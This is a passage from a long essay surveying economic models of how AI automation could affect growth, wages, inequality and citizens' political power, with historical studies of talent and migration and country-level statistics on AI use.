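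With their preferred value for the elasticity, unlimited automation of everything software now does would raise GDP by less than 1%. Unlimited automation of all the cognitive work people do, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise it by 18%, or by 50% if the elasticity were 0.5. Even if machines did 95% of all tasks without limit, output would rise only about 3.6-fold. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5%. One of their examples is helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

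These calculations assume that no more tasks are automated, but past growth came mainly from automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving but had never taken over another task. Their history of automation is uncertain because they asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated and when. If automation was half as fast as they assumed, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

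They then simulate an economy in which AI helps to produce ideas, and ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their earlier trend. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. (A real economy can't have infinite income, so this result mainly shows where the equations stop being useful.)

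In the slower simulation, growth looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always have to do 3% of them. We therefore couldn't use growth figures from the next few decades to work out which future we were heading for.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that Jones's fastest scenario now reaches 13% growth by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30%, because automation could happen earlier than Jones assumes. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces the disagreement mainly to how seriously each side takes weak links. Jones and Tonetti already allow for AI speeding up research, so their critics must argue that the list of tasks only people can do will shrink faster than it ever did in the computer industry. The forecasts for AI research suggest this is possible, but forecasts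 for nursing or building work would be more relevant, since those jobs are more likely to be the last weak links.

Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links could delay the benefits of AI while bringing forward its dangers. Growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, but an attacker can use AI to break just one, such as the banking system, and do great damage immediately.

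### What happens to human geniuses

In Jones's model, people differ only in the tasks they do. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) starts from Amodei's "country of geniuses" and distinguishes geniuses from ordinary knowledge workers.

They place all questions on a line and assume that everybody knows the answer to the one in the middle. Routine workers guess at other answers from that known one, so their answers become less reliable with distance and are worthless beyond a certain point. Geniuses work out new answers, at a cost that rises with the square of the distance. AI geniuses do the same but are somewhat less efficient than human ones. They are also available in unlimited numbers. The following values come from the paper's formulas, with illustrative numbers for the three abilities (q = 0.4, η = 2 and η for AI = 3):

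| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | AI genius | Human genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 (the furthest question) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Before AI arrives, a manager with only a few geniuses sends them to questions at a distance of 0.4, where routine workers stop being useful and a genius adds 0.68. After AI arrives, she sends them to the furthest questions, where they outdo AI by 0.25. Geniuses therefore keep the hardest work but add less than half as much as before. They would add nothing if AI became as efficient as they are.

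Routine workers keep their jobs at first, because organisations are slow to change who does what. In the long run, AI replaces all of them if it can give a useful answer to the hardest question those workers can handle, as it can in this example. People with unusual questions gain most, because many of those questions used to go unanswered.

The model has no wages and no price for compute, so it may make the outlook for routine workers seem worse than it is. The two kinds of worker are almost equally good at questions close to a known answer, so low-paid employees could keep that work if chips were expensive. The outlook for human geniuses may be too optimistic, because the model assumes that AI never overtakes them and so excludes the possibility that AI will do the best reasoning.

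In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025), an essay for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb say that AI could either reverse the growth in inequality or make it worse. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, presents a model that shows how either outcome could happen with AI of the same ability.

In one economic model, firms consist of workers who attempt problems and more knowledgeable "solvers" who help when the workers get stuck. Autonomous AI can do either job. The most knowledgeable people gain most from it, because they can supervise cheap AI workers, while people who know less have to compete with them. If AI can only give advice, the least knowledgeable people gain most, because they get expert help without new competition. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, so a government that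 restricted AI to giving advice would reduce inequality but give up some growth.

This result also depends on some people knowing more than the AI. Ide and Talamàs rank knowledge from 0 to 1 and always put AI below 1. *The Turing Valley* (2024) instead allows people and AI to have different strengths, as they do in practice. With abundant compute, AI tries every problem and passes people only the ones it fails to solve. When this division of work is the most profitable, a person's wage depends on how often she solves problems that AI couldn't.

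Suppose AI fails on 20 of every 100 problems, and doctors now see only those 20. A doctor who could solve 50 of the 100 alone, including 12 of the 20, would succeed with 60% of the problems she sees, up from 50%, so each hour of her time would be worth more than before. A colleague who could solve 70 of the 100, but only 2 of the 20, would add little to the AI. Ranking doctors by their overall exam scores would still put the colleague first.

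### If someone has to check the answers

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) predicts that people will increasingly earn money by checking work AI has already done, rather than by solving problems it can't. The cost of automating a task keeps falling with the price of compute, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience.

Suppose a model drafts a contract for $2 and a lawyer spends two hours checking it at $300 an hour. The contract costs $602, and a model 100 times cheaper would save the client only $1.98. The checking is what Jones calls a weak link. In an economy where checking is the weak link, pay for work whose quality is easy to measure falls towards the cost of the compute, no matter how long people once had to train for it. The money goes instead to people who can check results, owners of reliable data to check them against, and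 firms willing to insure the outcome.

The supply of people who can check AI's work could also shrink. Lawyers learn to spot a bad contract by drafting hundreds of simple ones, and firms will stop hiring juniors to do that if AI does it for $2. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which senior experts can earn money by recording what they know, but the records help train their replacements.

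Firms may also skip the check. If a bad contract costs the client $10,000 but the law firm pays only $500 of that, spending $600 to check the contract isn't worth it to the firm, even if the contract is certain to be bad. Catalini and colleagues warn that this could lead to a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises sharply while people get less and less of what they wanted. They propose liability rules that make firms pay for such harm, and public funding for the tools and data needed for checking.

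The theory depends on checking remaining expensive. Experts' slow review of AI's mathematical results supports that assumption, but software such as Lean can take over some checking completely. Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two may share blind spots. That is a good argument against asking a similar model for a second opinion, but a weaker one against formal proofs and laboratory tests, which don't depend on another model's judgement. People who check AI's work would then be paid most in fields where neither proofs nor tests are possible.

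### When AI learns to work in teams

So far each model has treated AI as an individual worker. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) ask what happens when AI systems form whole firms. The three work at Google DeepMind, though they say the paper isn't a company forecast. They separate competence (skill at tasks) from coordination (the ability to work well with others).

Their main example has 14 people: six coders, six writers and two coordinators who are poor at both tasks but help the others work together. A firm needs both coding and writing, which combine with ρ = −1, as in the formula above. Coders and writers therefore score only 1.8 alone but 5 in a balanced team, so a team of people can beat an AI that is better than the team's average member.

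How well workers coordinate determines how large a firm can usefully grow. In the example, the best size is 1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1, where c is the average coordination score. The coders and writers score 0.75, so their best firm size is six workers. At 0.9 it would be about 16, and at 0.99 it would be 174. If AI agents scored 1, a firm of them would have no best size, because each new agent would make the others more productive.

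| What AI can do | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Earn 4.15 | Earn 2.41 |
| Average human competence and coordination | Earn 2.90 | Earn 1.30 |
| Superhuman competence only | Earn 0.39 | Earn 0.48 |
| Coordination above 1 only | All keep work, in the smaller market | Some lose work |
| Both | Keep work in the smaller market | Lose work |

Wages here are measured relative to the cost of running one copy of the AI. Superhuman AI competence cuts specialists' pay by 91% and coordinators' pay by 80%, so managing AI comes to pay better than competing with it. That advantage disappears once AI also gets better at coordination. Wages would buy more than these figures suggest, because the firms' products also get cheaper.

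Jobs may disappear gradually or all at once. When Imas and colleagues raise the wage people could earn elsewhere and gradually increase AI's competence, mixed firms replace specialists a few at a time. When they increase AI's coordination instead, all 12 specialists lose their jobs when its coordination score reaches about 0.85, because AI-only firms then become cheaper than firms that employ people. In this second case, a government could not predict the job losses from employment figures.

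AI agents still coordinate badly. The paper cites 2025 studies in which teams of agents failed at 41–87% of tasks, and OpenAI's Noam Brown attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to agents working together. OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes equations suggests that coordination is improving, although its staff still steered them.

The example may overstate how much consumers gain. It assumes that the price of compute stays the same however much firms use, and that competition keeps even a giant AI firm from making a profit. A real firm that supplied most of a market could probably raise its prices.

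### When compute can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers an economy in which AI can do all useful work, including physical work, given enough compute, and compute grows without limit. Restrepo is an economist at Yale University and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

He divides work into bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy and science are probably bottlenecks, while crafts, hospitality and literature may be supplementary. AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, since leaving any of it to a fixed number of people would hold back growth. People may keep some supplementary jobs.

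If all work is bottleneck work, long-run output is proportional to the economy's compute plus the compute it would take to replace every worker. Today, more machines usually make each worker more productive, but in Restrepo's model, doubling the compute doesn't change a worker's contribution, because she adds only as much output as the compute needed to replace her. Her wage therefore stops rising while the economy keeps growing. When the economy has as much compute as it would take to replace all workers, wages make up half of income. When it has 99 times that amount, wages make up 1%, and almost all income goes to the owners of compute.

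Korinek and McKelvey's figures imply that renting an H100-equivalent chip cost about $2.30 an hour in 2025. If half an hour on that chip replaces an hour of expert work, as Milkweed estimated, nobody would pay a person more than about $1.20 for that hour.

Restrepo nevertheless shows that total wages would buy at least as much as before. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive market they would have no reason to accept less outside it. The $1.20 wage is consistent with this only if compute becomes more expensive as firms find more uses for it, or goods become much cheaper. The argument also applies only to total wages, so a surgeon whose rare skill becomes replaceable could lose a great deal while a cleaner gains. It fails if the zone has to compete with data centres for land and energy. Restrepo replies that AI would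 help to expand the supply of both, and that income from land and wages together would still rise, but people who own no land could still be worse off.

This long run may not be very far away. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does between 10^16 and 10^18 calculations a second, and that all the world's computers could do 10^21. Eight billion brains would then do 80,000 to 8 million times as many calculations as the computers. If the world's compute tripled each year from 2023, the date of the source for the computer estimate, it would catch up in 10 to 15 years. However, brains are a crude measure of the compute AI needs, and Restrepo's conclusion also requires AI that can do every job.

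Wages during the transition depend on what limits automation. If the limit is compute, AI takes over tasks gradually and total wages rise. If the limit is knowing how to automate each task, wages can drop suddenly when someone works out how. Meanwhile, people whose work AI can't yet do would earn large premiums, so inequality could rise sharply.

### What stays scarce

The models disagree about who gains mainly because they make different things scarce.

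| Model | What stays scarce | Who gains most | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | Tasks that only people can do | People who do those tasks | People who sell what AI also supplies |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Human geniuses | People with unusual questions | Routine knowledge workers |
| *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* | People who know more than AI | Top experts, or the least knowledgeable if AI only advises | People who compete with AI workers |
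| Catalini and colleagues | Trustworthy checking | Checkers, insurers and owners of reliable data | Juniors |
| Imas and colleagues | Human workers | Consumers | Specialists at first, then coordinators |
| Restrepo | Compute | Owners of compute | Experts with rare skills |

Owners of compute take nearly everything only in Restrepo's model, where compute replaces all other inputs. In the simple formula, the owners of reasoning lose income when it becomes plentiful. An economy could first resemble the simple formula and later Restrepo's model. A plumber might do very well out of AI for 20 years, because people still need her and everything else is cheap, then lose that advantage when robots can fix pipes. Top experts have less reason for optimism, since they gain only where they remain better than AI or are needed to check it.

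### If a state no longer needs its citizens' work

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that if most income goes to the owners of compute, citizens could lose political power as well as wages. States educate people and keep them healthy partly because they need taxpayers, skilled workers and soldiers. A government that could get its revenue from data centres and its work from AI would have less reason to do so. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of some oil-rich governments to neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need.

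*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument by claiming that economies, cultures and states have served people's interests partly because they couldn't run without people. Strikes work because employers need workers, and a ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. Replacing people with AI removes these checks one at a time. Each company or ministry that makes the switch is only trying to keep up with its competitors, so this can happen without any AI rebelling or anyone planning the outcome.

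Citizens might keep political influence through voting even if the economy no longer needed their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. But pensioners also live among working relatives who expect to grow old themselves, and a government that stopped paying pensions would face strikes and protests by people it needs. Nobody has seen how well elections protect citizens when a government could do without nearly all of them.

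Another reply is that governments could tax the gains and share them. Jones points out that if AI changes everything, there would be an enormous amount of income to share. Suppose output triples from 100 to 300 while wages halve from 65 to 32.5. A tax of about 12% on all other income would replace all the lost wages. Collecting it could be harder. Rich countries now raise about half of their tax revenue from income tax and social security contributions, mostly on wages, and owners can move chips abroad more easily than workers can move their families. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue for preserving governments' ability to raise and spend money at the scale AI may require, according to Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”*. If Drago and Laine are right, however, a government might not want to share the money.

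Citizens could instead own some of the compute. Restrepo suggests treating it as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns widely. Alaska does something similar with oil, and has paid residents a yearly dividend from a state fund since 1982. The dividend is popular, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget gap. Ownership is harder to cancel than a benefit, but people still depend on the state to respect it.

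The intelligence curse seems a more serious risk where governments already answer to few people. Norway, by contrast, was an established democracy when it found oil, and its government saved much of the revenue for future generations. The weak links that slow growth also preserve citizens' bargaining power. A state that still needs nurses, electricians and soldiers can't neglect all of its people, though it might neglect those whose work AI has taken over. Voters could therefore secure taxes or ownership rights more easily before AI can do most work than afterwards.

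### Are most societies short of intelligence?

Many countries are poor although better methods have been public knowledge for decades, which is a more basic reason to doubt that more reasoning would make a country much richer. North and South Korea had similar populations and a shared culture in 1945, and South Korea is now many times richer. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for research on how institutions, such as courts, property rights and limits on rulers, shape prosperity. On this view, institutions are a large part of X, and a government that ignores good advice today wouldn't benefit from ten times as much of it.

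The objection is strongest where somebody profits from the problem. Suppose a country's land records are so muddled that farmers can't prove they own their fields and banks won't lend to them. If the country is short of trained clerks, AI could read a century of deeds and sort out most of the records within months. But if a minister keeps the records muddled because relatives occupy some of the disputed land, the country already has all the intelligence it needs to fix them, and the minister could use AI to find more land with weak paperwork.

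## What history shows about talent and national strength

Governments that ignore good advice gain little from getting more. Other countries may have prospered through their most able people or by spreading inventions widely. Comparing rich countries with poor ones can't show which, because a rich country can also afford better schools and attract more talent. The better studies use cases where able people were spread unevenly within one country, or where a country suddenly gained or lost them.

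### Who read the Encyclopédie

Schooling predicts economic growth today but seems to have mattered little in the Industrial Revolution. Scandinavia was fully literate by about 1800 and still fell behind. Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014), in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, suspected that a small, scientifically minded elite played a part that literacy rates don't show. They estimated the size of this elite in almost 200 French cities from a publisher's list of more than 8,000 subscriptions to the Encyclopédie, the most important collection of scientific and technical knowledge in eighteenth-century France.

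Between 1750 and 1850, when France industrialised, cities with subscribers grew by about 67% and cities without any by about 30%. Bigger cities were more likely to have a subscriber, but among cities of similar size and location, those with subscribers still outgrew the others by roughly 16–28%. In the half-century before 1750, there was no significant difference in growth between the two groups. Local literacy rates didn't predict growth.

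The study's main weakness is that subscribers had money as well as knowledge, so their cities may have grown because they could pay for factories. Squicciarini and Voigtländer reply that the presence of noble families, a sign of wealth, predicted growth only where there were also many subscribers. They accept that an underlying factor, such as local culture, could have produced both the knowledgeable elite and the growth.

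Most subscribers weren't geniuses. Few of their names survive, but many of the known ones were noblemen, officials and entrepreneurs with an interest in science. They seem to have helped mainly by recognising good technology and getting it to work. In a survey of more than 14,000 French firms from 1839–47, firms in innovative industries were much more productive where subscribers had been numerous, but firms in old industries were not. So the best-known historical evidence for the value of an elite is also evidence that spreading inventions matters. Spreading them seems to have required a few people in each town who understood them.

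### What Germany lost and America gained

In 1933 the new Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish scientists, and many of them moved to the United States. In *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) measured the effect on American chemistry by comparing patenting by US inventors in the émigrés' research fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields and stayed high into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014). The study leaves out physics, where many of the most famous émigrés worked, because physicists' research was often secret and they didn't patent it, as Moser explained in *Jews who fled Nazis revolutionized US science, Stanford economist says* (2014).

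The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow quickly in America anyway, so Moser and colleagues also used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they could not have been planning around American demand. They again found a substantial increase. A harder problem is that the émigrés raised patenting by drawing new researchers into their fields rather than by making established American inventors more productive. Some of these newcomers would presumably have invented something else, so America's total gain was probably smaller than 31% suggests.

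*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of Nazi Germany's dismissal of scientists with those of the Allied bombing of university buildings. When a science department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations and didn't recover in the long run. If departments' output followed a bell curve, that drop would take an average department to about the 42nd percentile. Losing 10% of its buildings reduced a department's output by only a quarter as much, and the effect didn't last. Losing star scientists reduced output far more than losing others.

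That result may apply less to modern research, which depends more on expensive equipment. *The returns to physical capital in knowledge production*, by Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), examines what happened to scientists after fires, explosions and floods at research institutions. Those who lost only standard equipment recovered quickly, but those who lost equipment and materials they had built up for a particular purpose published less for a long time. AI chips are standard equipment in this sense, but a country that loses access to them can't simply order more, because so few companies make them.

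### Talent that goes unused

A country can also waste talent without driving anyone out. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad as teenagers. Participants from low-income countries later published 34% fewer papers than equally talented participants from rich countries, and their work received 56% fewer citations.

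Agarwal and Gaule treat olympiad scores as a measure of talent, but a high score can also give a teenager confidence or a place at a better university. They acknowledge in their appendix that they can't test this directly. A contestant who had little coaching but matched a well-coached one is probably more talented, in which case more talent is wasted than the figures show. On the other hand, a country still benefits from the talent of someone who gives up mathematics to run a company there, though publication counts don't capture this.

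### When the Soviet mathematicians arrived

The closest precedent for a sudden supply of top-level reasoning is the arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the West after the Soviet Union collapsed. For decades the Soviet state had restricted foreign travel, opened scientists' letters and required permission to publish abroad, so Soviet mathematics developed separately. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics.

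This gave Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, a natural comparison. If the newcomers affected their American colleagues, the effect should have been strongest on Americans who worked in Soviet specialities. The émigrés were few but exceptionally productive:

| Group | Number of mathematicians | Average papers, 1978–1991 | Average papers, 1992–2008 |
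|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 29,392 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Soviet émigrés to the United States | 336 | 17.8 | 27.2 |
| Soviet émigrés to other countries | 715 | 14.6 | 28.8 |
| Soviets who stayed | 11,173 | 8.1 | 7.6 |

The émigrés to the United States amounted to about 1% of American mathematicians but wrote about 5% as many papers as the Americans did after 1992. In the ten fields where Soviet mathematics had been relatively strongest, their share reached about 12%.

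Some Americans were delighted. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. A Soviet visitor knew of a large body of work on such problems. American mathematicians roughly tripled the share of their citations that went to Soviet research.

But American mathematicians in the same fields published less. One whose work overlapped completely with Soviet specialities would have written 2.2 fewer papers over 17 years than one whose work didn't overlap at all, a loss equal to about a third of the average American's output. A more typical loss would be well below a third, because complete overlap is an extreme case. Among the ten most prolific Americans, the overlap, measured as a correlation, ranged from about zero to 0.63. Americans in the same fields also became less likely to write a paper of outstanding importance,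 and the weaker ones more often moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing.

New mathematicians also struggled to find jobs. People from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13% of new faculty jobs in 1991–92, and unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs reached a record 12%. The émigrés' students did better than other students at the same universities, but students whose American advisers worked in fields where Soviet mathematicians specialized lost more than the émigrés' students gained.

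The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the ones that Americans no longer wrote. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total mathematical output in the United States grew much. They think this was mainly because university posts, journal pages and leading mathematicians' time to read were all limited.

The main weakness of this conclusion is that counts of papers and citations measure mathematics poorly when jobs and pages are fixed. If a better paper replaces a worse one, mathematics gains but the count stays the same. A solution to Diaconis's 20-year problem would count as one paper. The study also can't measure what engineers or physicists later did with Soviet ideas. It is much better evidence about what happened to the American competitors than about what America gained.

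The chemical industry was growing and could hire newcomers, and chemists could also patent their work, whereas mathematicians depended on a fixed number of university posts.

### Test scores and the "smart fraction"

Other researchers have looked for the effect of top talent by comparing countries. Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann (2012), in *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?*, related results on international school tests to economic growth in 50 countries from 1960 to 2000. Annual growth was 1.3 percentage points higher in countries where the share of top-scoring students was ten percentage points larger. The same difference in the share of students with basic skills was associated with only 0.3 points more growth.

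Relative to how much countries actually differ, the share of top students and the share of students with basic skills have effects of about the same size. Top students look four times as valuable when the comparison uses a difference of ten percentage points for both, but a difference that large is enormous for the share of top students and ordinary for the share with basic skills. A government could reasonably conclude that it should teach everyone to read and count.

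These results also don't establish that better scores cause growth. Many of the tests took place late in the period whose growth they are supposed to explain, when fast-growing countries could already afford better schools. Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye (2017) compared scores with growth in later years and found a much weaker relationship. Hanushek and Woessmann do have some evidence for a causal link. Immigrants to the United States who went to school in high-scoring countries earn more, while immigrants from the same countries who went to American schools do not. This suggests that good schooling raises a person's earnings, but it doesn't show how an elite affects a country.

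Under the stronger "smart fraction" hypothesis, a country's wealth depends on the share of its people above some level of intelligence. An anonymous web author called La Griffe du Lion proposed in 2002 that income per person is proportional to the share of people with an IQ of at least 108. Heiner Rindermann and James Thompson (2011) used school tests to estimate ability in 90 countries. An extra IQ point among the top 5% was associated with $468 more income per person, compared with $229 for an extra point in the national average.

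The effect of a country's average score is hard to separate from the effect of its top scores, because countries with high averages nearly always have high top scores too. In its original form, the hypothesis makes them impossible to separate, because it assumes that every country has the same bell curve around a different average. The average then determines the smart fraction exactly. If the average is 100, 30% of people score above 108, and if it is 90, about 12% do. Under that assumption, a good fit between income and the smart fraction wouldn't show whether the elite matters more than everyone else.

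The data on national IQs are also very poor. The best-known set is by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who had test results for only 81 of 185 countries and estimated the rest from neighbouring countries. Many of the samples were small or unrepresentative. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2010) reviewed the African studies more systematically and got an average of about 82 for sub-Saharan Africa, compared with Lynn and Vanhanen's figure of less than 70. Even 82 may not reflect ability, since scores also depend on schooling and familiarity with the kinds of puzzles in the tests. Average scores in rich countries rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, as health and schooling improved. Wealth therefore raises IQ scores, so a correlation between the two can't show that an intelligent elite made a country rich.

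### China's selective classes

China is making a major effort to develop human talent. The East Asian Institute (2025) describes a national recruitment plan, started in 2020, that gives priority to elite students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The most gifted can enter special programmes such as Tsinghua University's Yao Class or Peking University's Turing Class and General AI Class.

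China is also betting on education beyond its elite, and more than 500 of its universities now offer degrees in AI. Brown, in *Chinese education and the plan for technology dominance*, considers the country's 5 million graduates in science and technical subjects its greatest asset. If China does well, it will be hard to tell whether the Yao Class or the 500 universities were responsible.

### Ding on spreading inventions

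Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, would probably credit the 500 universities. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have risen by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or the computer, throughout their economies, which takes decades and many competent engineers. He contrasts this view with the more familiar idea that a country rises by dominating the most exciting new industry and collecting the profits.

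One of his cases is the period from about 1870 to 1914. Germany had the best chemists in the world, and its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes. By 1914 Germans had won about ten Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry, while Americans had won two. Yet the United States, not Germany, overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding argues that this happened because American firms used machine tools to make interchangeable parts, first for guns and later for sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and engineers agreed on standard sizes for parts such as screws, so a method that worked in one industry could spread to others.

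The United States had other advantages, though, including a huge domestic market, which made mass production profitable, and plenty of coal, iron, copper and oil. The economic historian Gavin Wright argued in 1990 that this abundance of minerals was a main reason for American industrial success. Ding has only three main cases, too few to separate the effect of diffusion from the winners' other advantages. Causation could also run the other way, since a prosperous country can afford to replace its machines sooner.

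Ding's thesis and the French evidence are more compatible than the labels "elite" and "diffusion" suggest. A provincial manufacturer who read about new machinery and installed it belonged to an elite by the standards of 1770, but he was also spreading someone else's invention. Neither supports the idea that a country prospers simply because the best reasoning happens there. If the same is true of AI, the share of firms that use it well will matter more than which country has the highest-scoring model.

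### What carries over to AI

The Soviet émigrés could fill 336 posts, whereas only the supply of chips limits the number of AI copies, so AI could make the crowding much worse. American statisticians escaped most of the Soviet competition because so few Soviets worked on statistics, but a general AI system competes in every field at once. AI doesn't need a professorship, so it may leave more jobs for people than the émigrés did, unless universities decide they need fewer mathematicians. It still competes for readers' attention, which was already scarce in the 1990s and has been scarcer since OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts in one day.

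Copying also weakens the link between talent and place. America gained from the German chemists because they lived there and drew Americans into their fields, and those Americans stayed when the émigrés retired. A country that rents AI gets answers, but it doesn't automatically get new specialists. Borjas and Doran cite two of Waldinger's earlier studies of Germany, which found that doctoral students suffered when their eminent supervisors left but the supervisors' colleagues did not. If great scientists matter to those around them mostly as teachers, a country that replaces its own with rented AI could lose that teaching, and the loss wouldn't show up in its output for a generation. AI may be a good teacher too, and for a gifted teenager in a poor country it could be far better than what is available now. But it can't give her a research job, and Agarwal and Gaule's results suggest that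 talent alone isn't enough.

The French case suggests that even rented AI works best where some people can judge its output. But the lesson may apply less strongly to AI, because a manufacturer in 1780 had to understand a machine from engravings and a few pages of text, whereas today an AI system can answer a manufacturer's questions and adapt its advice to the factory.

History has the weakest precedents for withdrawal, in which a country loses access to a model it rents. The Nazi government drove its scientists out, but no government could cut off America's access to the chemists who had settled there, and a machine tool kept working after its maker went bankrupt. The nearest case may be the First World War, which cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side. Iaria and Waldinger (2016), in *Frontier Knowledge and the Creation of Ideas*, used this break to study how much research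 depends on the latest work from abroad, and found that scientists who had relied on it suffered more than those who had relied on research at home. A country that lost a rented model would lose all of it at once, whereas these scientists kept the journals they already had.

Britain tried to keep its industrial lead by banning skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. Artisans and machines still left the country, and some emigrants had memorised machine designs. Nobody can memorise a frontier AI model, and customers abroad see only its answers. But rivals can train their own models on those answers, and an export ban can't recall a model whose weights have already been released.

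## Which countries use AI and what output has changed

Ding argues that countries gain from a new technology mainly by spreading it. If so, the number of people who use AI could matter more than which country builds it. Microsoft estimates how many people in each country use AI at all, while Anthropic estimates how much people in each country use Claude, and different countries lead the two rankings.

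### Use by country

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3% the quarter before. The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1%. The United States, which has about three quarters of the world's AI computing power, came 21st with 31.3%. Other leading markets were Singapore, Norway, France and Ireland (Microsoft, 2026), with Ireland fourth at 48.4% (Digital Watch, *Worldwide AI adoption surges, new report shows*).

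Microsoft starts from anonymised data on its own platforms and scales them up to each country's population. Somebody who asked one question counts as much as somebody who works with AI all day. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft uses the regional average for countries with too little data, so several countries in sub-Saharan Africa have identical values. The ranking therefore can't show which country uses AI least.

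Anthropic scores a country's use of Claude by dividing its share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means the country uses Claude as much as its working-age population would predict. The latest scores, from June 2026, cover 121 countries. The Tunisian score below comes from THD's *IA : la Tunisie se classe 48e sur 121 pays* and the others from El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude*.

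| Country | Claude use relative to population |
|---|---|
| Australia | 6.40 |
| Singapore | 5.81 |
| Switzerland | 5.02 |
| Luxembourg | 4.85 |
| New Zealand | 4.84 |
| Uruguay | 1.89 |
| Tunisia | 1.40 |
| Brazil | 0.96 |
| Mexico | 0.63 |
| Haiti | 0.14 |

The average working-age Australian uses Claude about 46 times as much as the average Haitian. In September 2025, Anthropic found that Nigeria used Claude 0.2 times as much as its working-age population would predict, and India 0.27 times as much. It also found that use per person correlates strongly with income. India is Claude's second-largest market in total but ranked 101st of 116 countries per person, about what its income would predict, according to The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026). Total use is a better measure of how much AI reasoning a country gets, while use per person better shows how widely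 AI has spread.

People in rich countries can more easily afford a subscription, and more of them have desk jobs, so the correlation between AI use and income doesn't show that AI makes countries richer. The share of their work that Claude users say AI can do is about 10 percentage points higher in poorer countries than in rich ones. Even in a country with few users, those users' jobs could change a great deal.

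Both sources are weak on China. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there, and Microsoft has limited data on parts of China, as well as on Russia and Iran. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) adds that Microsoft's measure leaves out AI built into other software, such as office programs. Neither company can easily track the use of open-weight models on people's own machines, so an engineer in Shenzhen who works all day with a local copy of a Chinese model might not appear in either ranking.

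### What people use AI for

Most use of Claude is fairly ordinary. Anthropic (2026) found that 17% of conversations in its chat and office products produced explanations, 15% produced documents and reports, 11% produced personal guidance, and about a sixth produced code and other technical work. In May 2026, 43% of conversations worldwide were for work, 40% were personal and 16% were for coursework, according to THD.

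Countries with similar scores can use AI very differently. In Tunisia, coursework made up 52% of conversations in May, up from 43% in April, probably because exams were approaching. In India, 45% of tasks belonged to software occupations, and four states with large technology industries accounted for more than half of the country's use. Learning calculus from Claude may make a Tunisian student a better engineer in five years, but it doesn't add to the country's expert reasoning now.

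In conversations that produced an academic paper, 15% of users' prompts needed a PhD-level education to understand. This measures reading difficulty, so it could include a request to check the spelling in a very difficult text. Only 10% of chat and office conversations ran on Opus, one of Anthropic's most capable models, compared with 54% of sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming agent.

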